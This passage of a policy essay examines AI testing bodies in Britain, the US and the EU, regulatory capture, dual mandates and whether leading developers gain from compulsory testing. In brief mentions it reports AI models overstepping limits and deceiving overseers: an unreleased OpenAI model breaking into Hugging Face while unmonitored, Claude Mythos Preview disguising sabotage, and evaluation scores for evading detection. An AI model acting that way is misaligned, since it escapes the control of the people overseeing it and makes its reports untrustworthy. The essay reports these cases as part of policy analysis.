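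Another evaluator, the security company Irregular, reached a different conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The model also succeeded at 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's test put little weight on this skill, which had barely improved, because its network had automated protection but no defenders to evade. Irregular and AISI used different targets, and both sets of results may be right, but a government would get a different answer depending on which it relied on.

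The rating also concerns ability, which is only part of the decision to release a model. OpenAI judged for itself that its safeguards were good enough, and that judgment affects the public more than the rating does. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, may stop many of the remaining 8.5%.

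### What the borrowed label might mean

A testing body that adopts a company's definition of danger may already be captured or becoming so. The company would then control which findings alarmed ministers, and it could raise the threshold after a bad result without needing anything from the testers. Critics have also objected to the thresholds OpenAI chose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High threshold for hacking as vague and the Critical one as "extremely high". The Critical threshold was attainable, since a model reached it less than 18 months after OpenAI published that version of the framework in April 2025, but a model could do serious damage without reaching it.

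The Astra evaluation is poor evidence of capture. OpenAI gave the model its most severe rating, delayed parts of its development and release, and introduced monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. By agreeing with the rating, AISI made it harder for OpenAI to play down the danger later. A severe rating may make a model look powerful to customers, so caution may not have been OpenAI's only motive. But to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that AISI's use of the rating harmed the public and that OpenAI had worked to bring this about.

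A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI's definition was the best one available. Few people outside the developers have experience with models this capable, and officials inventing a scale in a hurry might have produced a worse one. Readers also knew OpenAI's rating already and wanted to know whether to believe it. These are good reasons to borrow a company's description of what a model can do, but they give less support for borrowing its view of how much risk is acceptable.

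AISI can also hold a company to its own definition. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, AISI's result would have exposed the discrepancy, and OpenAI could not easily have dismissed a standard it had written. In California, such a finding might help the attorney general argue that a company had broken its framework, but nobody in Britain has an equivalent power.

This approach is less useful for comparing companies. The AI Security Institute expects to test models from other developers, who use different frameworks. If an Anthropic model broke into Zero Energy just as easily, Anthropic might give it a different label and different safeguards.

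### When a developer loosens its threshold

A good way to tell these explanations apart is to see what officials do when a company relaxes its own rules. Captured officials would relax theirs too, while officials who had adopted the company's rule to hold it to its word would keep the old version and point out the change.

California's law makes it hard to stop a developer from loosening its framework. The developer may do so if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can see the change, but the legal threshold changes along with the company's own threshold.

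The EU's treatment of manipulation is somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI's original framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped the category in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument for this "entirely unpersuasive" in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Three months later the EU listed harmful manipulation among the four risks that companies had to assess.

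OpenAI put the category back in its framework for the EU, but without any tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, since an influence campaign may be easier to recognise from how people use a model than from a laboratory test. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, so it is possible to write one. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, and the AI Office may have seen more detail. If the Office has accepted the category without a threshold, however, the EU has little basis for deciding which results are dangerous.

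OpenAI may soon provide another case. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached Critical, its highest threshold. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The timing is awkward, but the new rules could well be stricter, given that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face while the company was not monitoring it. OpenAI was still using the Critical rating in November. If it later narrows the definition, AISI could show its independence by continuing to report results against the old one.

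The people who apply the threshold inside the company may also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The current framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises that it will first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and that it will keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune reported that the clause could apply even to a model with a critical level of risk. The clause makes some commercial sense, because holding back a model does less good when a similar one is already available. But a government that adopted it would let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

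### Thresholds set outside the companies

Governments have set numerical thresholds for AI mostly to decide which models a law covers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Officials can check these numbers more easily than a claim about "hardened targets", but the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to a model's danger.

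Attempts to go further have made little progress. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris summit produced none. In California, the 2024 bill SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the courts the final say on what was acceptable. Large parts of the industry fought the bill, the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 later left the thresholds to companies. This sequence looks more like capture that weakens regulation than anything in AISI's Astra report does. But academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and the governor objected that it regulated models by size instead of by how people used them, so it is hard to know whether the bill would have become law without the industry's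 lobbying.

Companies also help write shared standards. Their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes technical guidance on frameworks, and OpenAI lists the forum among its sources of advice. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the forum reports that every member's framework covers advanced cyber threats, but concedes that setting thresholds "can be challenging". On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for common safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It has also called, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for "harmonized frameworks" and stronger public institutions to test models before release. A common standard would stop one company from loosening its threshold alone, but the largest developers might well have written the first draft.

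Handing the work to a standards body would not necessarily keep companies out. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. That committee deals mainly with high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, not danger thresholds for frontier models. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. About 1,000 people took part, and developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Companies could argue for their positions repeatedly, but they did not write the final text.

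Independent drafters may not stay independent. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report that first proposed "trust but verify", has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents under SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of them tailored their advice to a future employer, but few people can write these rules.

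Older industries show that a government can set a limit without knowing as much as the companies it regulates. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a guideline that an industry should not expose workers to a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, or members of the public to a risk above 1 in 10,000. Companies calculate the risk from their own plants, and regulators argue with them about the calculation, but a company whose plant fails to meet the limit can't raise it.

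AI regulators could not copy this directly, because nobody can yet convert a success rate on a simulated network into a number of expected deaths. SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be, but not how likely one must be before a model becomes unacceptable. Legislators could set that probability and let engineers debate how to estimate it. Before a test like AISI's, officials could also state which result would require more safeguards, so that neither they nor the developer could choose the threshold after seeing the score.

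## Can one body both promote AI and police it?

Officials who set their own danger thresholds might still hesitate to apply them if their department also wanted the AI industry to grow. A body has a dual mandate when law or politics makes it responsible for both promoting and policing an industry. American governments have split up older agencies for this reason, and some members of Congress now want to move CAISI out of its current parent agency.

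### How promotion can crowd out testing

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. In AI policy, growth is much easier to measure than safety, because a minister can count data centres and jobs but not the cyberattacks that testing prevented.

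Suppose the head of a testing body moves five engineers from testing models to helping companies win export orders, which brings in £20 million a year. With fewer engineers testing, the body misses something serious once in 20 years, at a cost of £2 billion. That averages £100 million a year, so the public loses far more than it gains. But the decision looks like good management in 19 years out of 20, and the head will probably have left before the failure happens.

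Budgets can have a similar effect. A testing body may find it easier to get money by promising growth than by promising safety, but it then has to deliver that growth. If one senior official oversees both the people who test a company and the people who court its investment, a tester who delays a launch makes trouble for a colleague and may be less likely to be promoted. A minister who plans to announce a company's new data centre would also rather not publish a damaging report about its model just beforehand.

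This can happen without any company asking for it, so it isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. But it can make capture easier, because a company that wants a milder report will find officials in the same body whose job is to help it.

People who promote an industry do have one good reason to want strict tests, since a disaster could turn customers against all its products. That incentive is strongest when everyone can see the failure and its cause, as in a plane crash, and weaker when a harm is hard to trace to a particular model.

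### What each body has to do

CAISI's duties lean towards promotion. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure, Mitchell reported. By the autumn of 2026 the administration had renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its current duties include testing models for national security risks, but also helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

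That last duty could bring CAISI into conflict with other testing bodies. If Britain made testing compulsory, CAISI might have to argue against the law that gave AISI secure access to American models.

CAISI's superiors also have other priorities. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with CAISI's concern for safety. In August, CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), joined a national programme to accelerate AI innovation (NIST, 2026). Other NIST centres do that work, but NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also CAISI's acting director.

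AISI began in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025 the department announced AISI's new name and an agreement to explore how Anthropic's models could improve public services. That July it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI, which said it would consider investing in British data centres and share more technical information with AISI. An agreement with Google DeepMind followed in December, covering an automated science laboratory and joint research with AISI. None of these agreements is legally binding, but they mean that the government tests models from companies whose investment and products it wants.

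AISI's move to the Cabinet Office puts some distance between its testers and the department that signed these agreements, though the Cabinet Office serves prime ministers, who also want investment. The agreements haven't stopped AISI from publishing unflattering results. In April 2026, more than a year after the Anthropic agreement, it published its findings on how Claude Mythos Preview disguised sabotage.

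The EU's AI Office has the clearest dual mandate of the three. The European Commission set it up in 2024 both to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and to encourage European companies to develop and use AI. Separate units handle safety, compliance, robotics research and innovation policy, but they all sit under one director. The conflict matters more here because the Office has legal powers. A promotional duty can affect what CAISI studies and publishes, but at the AI Office it could also affect whether a company pays a fine.

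### CAISI's record in 2026

CAISI lost much of its influence in 2026. Most of the pressure on it appears to have come from the White House, and the developers' role is harder to establish.

| Event in 2026 | Apparent source of pressure | Evidence that industry wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal, April | White House, on some accounts | None |
| Halt to published assessments, June | White House officials | None; OpenAI had just asked for a stronger CAISI |
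| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Cabinet and White House officials | Amazon raised the alarm, but there is no evidence that it asked for controls |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | None; the limits delayed OpenAI's wider release |
| Fall's resignation, July | Unknown | None |
| Plan to move senior staff, October | White House | None |

The export controls on Anthropic, which followed Amazon's warning about Fable, are the hardest of these to classify. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw in Fable's safeguards during a call with White House officials on another subject, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The controls came the next day. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's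 most capable models, but the administration restricted only Anthropic's. Cybersecurity experts later wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

A company could use such a warning to hurt a competitor, but Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, also stood to lose from its troubles. A source told Reuters that Jassy was not the only technology leader to raise concerns that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Arab News, 2026). Allies of rival firms might have influenced what followed, though nobody has shown that they did.

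Officials may also have had their own reasons for acting. They suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). David Sacks, who had long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused its requests. He denied that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon was the reason (Fortune, 2026).

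CAISI was only a minor participant. It seems to have tested the model days before the controls, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing, received Amazon's complaint, while CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings elsewhere in Washington (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*). A company has little need to capture a testing body if it can take its concerns directly to a cabinet member.

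CAISI also played only a minor part in the administration's dealings with OpenAI. In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The restrictions ended in early July. A White House official then said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). If so, OpenAI had followed an informal request that was not based on any published standard. The request was political direction, and it went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

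### The halt to published assessments

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a sensible reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole report.

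The order also gave some of the most important testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. CISA was poorly equipped for this because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center. Some officials thought the new group would duplicate work CAISI already did.

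The halt was only partial, as CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). A body that reports on foreign models but not American ones helps to promote American companies, whatever its staff intend. There may also be an innocent explanation, since anyone could download GLM-5.2 and CAISI could therefore test it without handling a developer's secrets.

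Even the case for openness was partly about promotion. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible. He argued that open findings help American researchers, and praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). A body with a duty to promote AI can therefore have reason to publish findings as well as to withhold them, depending on whose weaknesses they would reveal.

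Fall resigned in July, three months after taking the job. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. By the end of September, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, although the president's AI plan had given CAISI 17 tasks (NIST's *Careers at CAISI*).

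In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the move might bring CAISI more attention and money. The move would also place some CAISI staff under one of the officials who had stopped CAISI from publishing.

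Political direction can damage a testing body as badly as capture can, but the remedies differ. A law requiring CAISI to publish its findings might have prevented the halt in June, while stricter rules on contact with developers would not have.

### Three American agencies with dual mandates

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. Its budget decisions show how promotion can weaken regulation. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the head of its reactor programme, Milton Shaw, favoured a new type of reactor over safety research on the water-cooled ones that power companies were already building. The regulatory staff needed that research but did not control its funding. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office, and promotion to a separate energy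 agency.

The new regulator inherited many of the old one's staff and habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the new agency regulated.

In autumn 1996, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation but left the agency's organisation unchanged. A ValuJet airliner had crashed in Florida that May after a fire in a cargo hold, killing 110 people. Investigators partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, which it had earlier rejected as too expensive for the benefit. Critics said that its duty to promote aviation conflicted with safety. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they were addressing public perceptions and did not intend to change how the FAA worked.

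The change seems to have done little to reduce the FAA's closeness to the industry. In 2008 a congressional committee heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft overdue for mandatory crack inspections. The committee's chairman criticised the agency for treating airlines as customers. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Changing an agency's stated purpose does little if the same managers keep judging its staff in the same way.

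The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The government then split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. A presidential commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had taken priority over safety, but it also criticised the service's lack of money and technical expertise.

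The split addressed the first problem more directly than the second. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

### Carrigan's objection

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks reformers are too quick to blame dual mandates after a disaster. His study of the Gulf spill appears in Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture, and he developed the argument in *Structured to Fail?* (2017).

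Carrigan points out that the Minerals Management Service had already put revenue collection and offshore safety in separate branches. The agency's most notorious scandal involved a Colorado office that sold the government's share of oil and did not inspect rigs. Staff there accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry employees. But a later investigation found that some safety inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, such as sports tickets and hunting trips.

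He also argues that the service largely did what politicians and the public wanted. When petrol prices soared in 2008, Congress allowed a long-standing ban on drilling off much of the coast to expire. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama proposed opening more waters to drilling. Offshore rigs had spilled relatively little oil in the preceding decades, so few people were demanding stricter inspection. If the cause was national demand for oil and too much confidence in the industry's record, a separate safety bureau might have behaved much the same.

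Carrigan found that American agencies that combined regulation with other work tended to perform worse. But governments often combine jobs that need close coordination, and those jobs may be harder to do well under any structure. The comparison therefore can't show how much splitting an agency would improve its performance.

His argument is useful for judging CAISI. In June the orders came largely from officials outside the Commerce Department, so the department's interest in the success of American AI doesn't fully explain CAISI's troubles. A separate agency with the same small budget and no legal role could have received the same treatment.

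### What a split would gain and lose

Giving promotion and testing to separate agencies makes disagreement visible. If one agency wants a model on the market and the other thinks it unsafe, they have to argue, and someone outside both may learn of it. Inside one agency, a single manager can settle the question before anyone writes it down. A separate testing body also can't point to growth figures to excuse missing a serious danger.

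Splitting the two roles between agencies could deprive testers of considerable expertise. People who help companies adopt AI learn how customers use it and where it fails, which testers need to know. A testing body could hire its own experts, but few people have the skills, and the two agencies would compete for them. The testing body might also get less voluntary help from developers if it had nothing to offer in return. Compulsory access would reduce this problem, though engineers could still be less forthcoming.

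If a testing agency were moved away from ministers, the larger loss may be its influence. AISI has no power over developers, but Transformer considers it more influential within its government than CAISI is in Washington, partly because it works closely with other agencies and the prime minister's office. A more distant agency would find it easier to write an unwelcome report, but ministers could more easily ignore it.

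The American proposals differ in how far they would separate CAISI from NIST and the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's role into law and commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed putting it in the Department of Energy, War or State instead. None of these would be neutral, since the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, the Department of War buys their products and the State Department represents American interests abroad.

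In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to ensure that CAISI had enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models, and the capacity to test them independently (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Judging by CAISI's 2026 record, those resources and that capacity may matter more than which department it belongs to.

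Even if separate bodies promote and test AI, somebody in government will still have to weigh safety against growth, because a president or prime minister is responsible for both. But separation can let testers finish and record their findings before anyone makes that choice.

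## Would leading firms profit from compulsory testing?

Critics of compulsory testing expect it to help the leading developers by raising their competitors' costs. But the leading developers would also have to pay for tests and wait longer to sell their models, so whether they would profit depends on how these costs compare with the sales they would gain.

### How a firm can gain from a cost it also pays

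In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and some of their customers move to the firm. Raising competitors' costs is safer than cutting prices to drive them out of business, because the firm doesn't have to sell at a loss and can gain even if its competitors survive.

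A well-known example is a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, in which a small coal company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery and needed fewer workers per ton of coal, so a wage rise would have hurt them less.

In the simplest case, where prices stay the same, a developer gains from a testing law only if

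m × S > T + D

Here m is the firm's profit margin on extra sales, S is the sales it wins from competitors, T is the cost of testing and D is the profit it loses through delay.

Suppose a developer pays $5 million for tests and loses $50 million because its models go on sale later. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it must win more than $110 million in sales from its competitors to profit from the law. Most of its cost comes from the delay, so it should care much more about how quickly the testers work than about what they charge.

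The same $5 million test would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. This is why critics expect tests to drive small firms out of business. But if the $50 million company closed and all its customers moved to one leading developer, that developer would still gain less than half the extra sales it needed to recover its costs. If five leaders each faced $55 million in costs and shared the new sales equally, their competitors would have to lose more than $550 million in sales, the entire revenue of eleven such companies, before the leaders profited.

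This calculation leaves out higher prices and future competition, both of which make the law more attractive to the leaders. With weaker competitors, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could recover its $55 million by raising prices just over half a percent, provided its customers stayed. A start-up that earns $50 million today might become a serious competitor in five years, so keeping it small could be worth much more to the leaders than its current sales.

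### Which developers would pay

Size thresholds can remove most of this advantage, because a law can't raise the costs of companies it exempts. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train very large models and also have high AI revenue or research spending. The journalist 陈 (2026) counts five that would currently qualify in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The $50 million company in the example would pay nothing, while each of the five would have new costs and no obvious way to take sales from the smaller company.

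Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add duties as companies grow. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess their safeguards continually.

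A company that had just reached the top tier would have about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so paying an evaluator $5 million a year would take about 0.3% of it. Comparing costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on younger companies. A developer that has earned $50 million but spent $1 billion of its investors' money can probably afford an audit. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's backers argues that the spending thresholds would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

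Some burdens on small companies would remain. The lowest tier has no revenue threshold, so a new company with no sales could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also adds the computing power used to create the original model to the power a developer uses to modify it, so a small company that adapted someone else's very large open-weight model might qualify as a frontier developer.

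Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This partly addresses Dean Ball's worry that a fixed computing threshold would gradually cover smaller firms. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to those models.

Open-weight developers would have a harder time than others of the same size. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights could require a new risk assessment and another published report. An order suspending a model would normally also cover any modified version, whoever made it. OpenAI could comply by switching off a model on its own servers, but a company that had released a model's weights could not get the copies back.

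Companies that sell access to closed models could therefore gain more from weakening open-weight competitors than from shutting out small start-ups. A business that could no longer get an American open-weight model from its supplier might start paying for Claude or GPT. Or it might download a Chinese model, in which case the leading American firms would have paid for the tests without gaining a customer.

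### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic is a leading developer whose public position can be compared with its private lobbying. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Since June, the company had publicly argued that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

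Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both set roughly the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53. Both rely on private evaluators rather than a government testing body such as CAISI, and neither would make a developer wait for approval before selling a model. The table compares the two, using the description of Anthropic's draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

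| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them and must find them independent of the AI industry | They certify themselves, and the department cannot set standards for them |
| Stopping a model | The commerce secretary can order a suspension for up to 45 days, or 90 days after a full written finding, and can renew the longer order | The department must persuade a federal court, which does not defer to the department or the evaluators |
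| State laws | Overrides new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides similar laws, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months. According to 陈, the act would give developers 72 hours to report serious incidents to the government, while Anthropic's draft would allow 15 days.

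Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it on sale.

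陈 instead reads the draft as imposing a high cost of entry on latecomers, but acknowledges that most start-ups would be exempt, which makes the argument fairly weak. If evaluators competed to be lenient, testing would also be a poor barrier, because a newcomer could hire a lenient evaluator as easily as Anthropic could. If Congress had passed the draft and it had served Anthropic at the public's expense, the problem would more likely have been weakening capture than entry-barrier capture.

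Anthropic also had a reason to fear the government. In June officials had restricted its Fable model without explaining their standard, and both Hashim and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz think the draft is an attempt to protect the company from similar treatment. The FRONTIER Act would also limit officials' discretion by barring other parts of the federal government from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A wish for legal protection explains some of Anthropic's draft, but not its proposal that evaluators certify themselves.

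Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for companies' security and in its treatment of models that escape their developers' control or automate AI research. A company that wanted only to weaken regulation would have had little reason to include these provisions.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said lawmakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his response at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that officials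 could never use the power. He also said the draft would not replace export controls, so it might not have prevented the order against Fable.

Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because an AI disaster might be impossible to undo. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

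According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what he personally intended. But members of Congress had received it from Anthropic's lobbyists and had good reason to treat it as the company's position.

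The draft also shows attempted influence, not capture, because Congress has not passed it. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee.

### The Massachusetts proposal

The leading developers openly opposed each other over a proposal in Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the results would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

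Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it and preferred Illinois's law, which requires one audit a year, mainly to check that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to checking a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts review to dismantling its engine. He argued that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

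OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a defensive tool is less useful if it arrives after the attackers' tools. But OpenAI also sells the models that the reviews might delay, so its public argument is hard to separate from its commercial interest. Anthropic's motives are also unclear. Supporting the reviews would fit Salop and Scheffman's theory if Anthropic expected to pass them at lower cost than OpenAI or Google, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the models are dangerous.

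The proposal may never become law. The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed its own version of the bill 148–2 without the AI rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by 3 December, and the session ends on 5 January 2027.

### What the leading firms seem to want

Anthropic's leaked draft could have overridden the Massachusetts reviews that the company had praised two months earlier. This partly fits Anthropic's earlier position, because it had supported state laws in the absence of a federal standard. But it had also said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The draft hardly meets that condition, because it would have replaced public reviews every four months with a system in which evaluators certified themselves.

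Leading firms may mainly want a weak federal law that replaces stricter state ones. The existing laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Overriding them would save developers some trouble, but a lenient federal law would be much more valuable to the firms if several states passed laws like the Massachusetts proposal.

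Even a developer that fully accepted the need for testing would prefer one national evaluation to a slightly different one in each of 50 states. A company's support for a single national law is therefore less telling than the strength of the federal standard it accepts in return. Anthropic's draft set a weak standard, and the Illinois law, which OpenAI prefers as a template, does not require an independent judgement of how dangerous a model is.

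There is less evidence for the theory that the leading firms want strict tests to shut out competitors. If they shared that strategy, we would expect all three companies to have supported the strictest state proposal, but only Anthropic did. The Massachusetts vote is an imperfect test of the theory, however, because the proposal applied only to leading developers and would have burdened newcomers little. OpenAI and Google might have supported a rule that covered all developers.

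The companies probably want different things. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for demanding rules that would bind all its main competitors, but its draft would have made it difficult for officials to stop any single model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI has put more emphasis on uniform rules and fewer interruptions. Each position has commercial benefits for the company that holds it, but the industry does not seem to have a common plan to keep others out.

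### Toy testing after 2008

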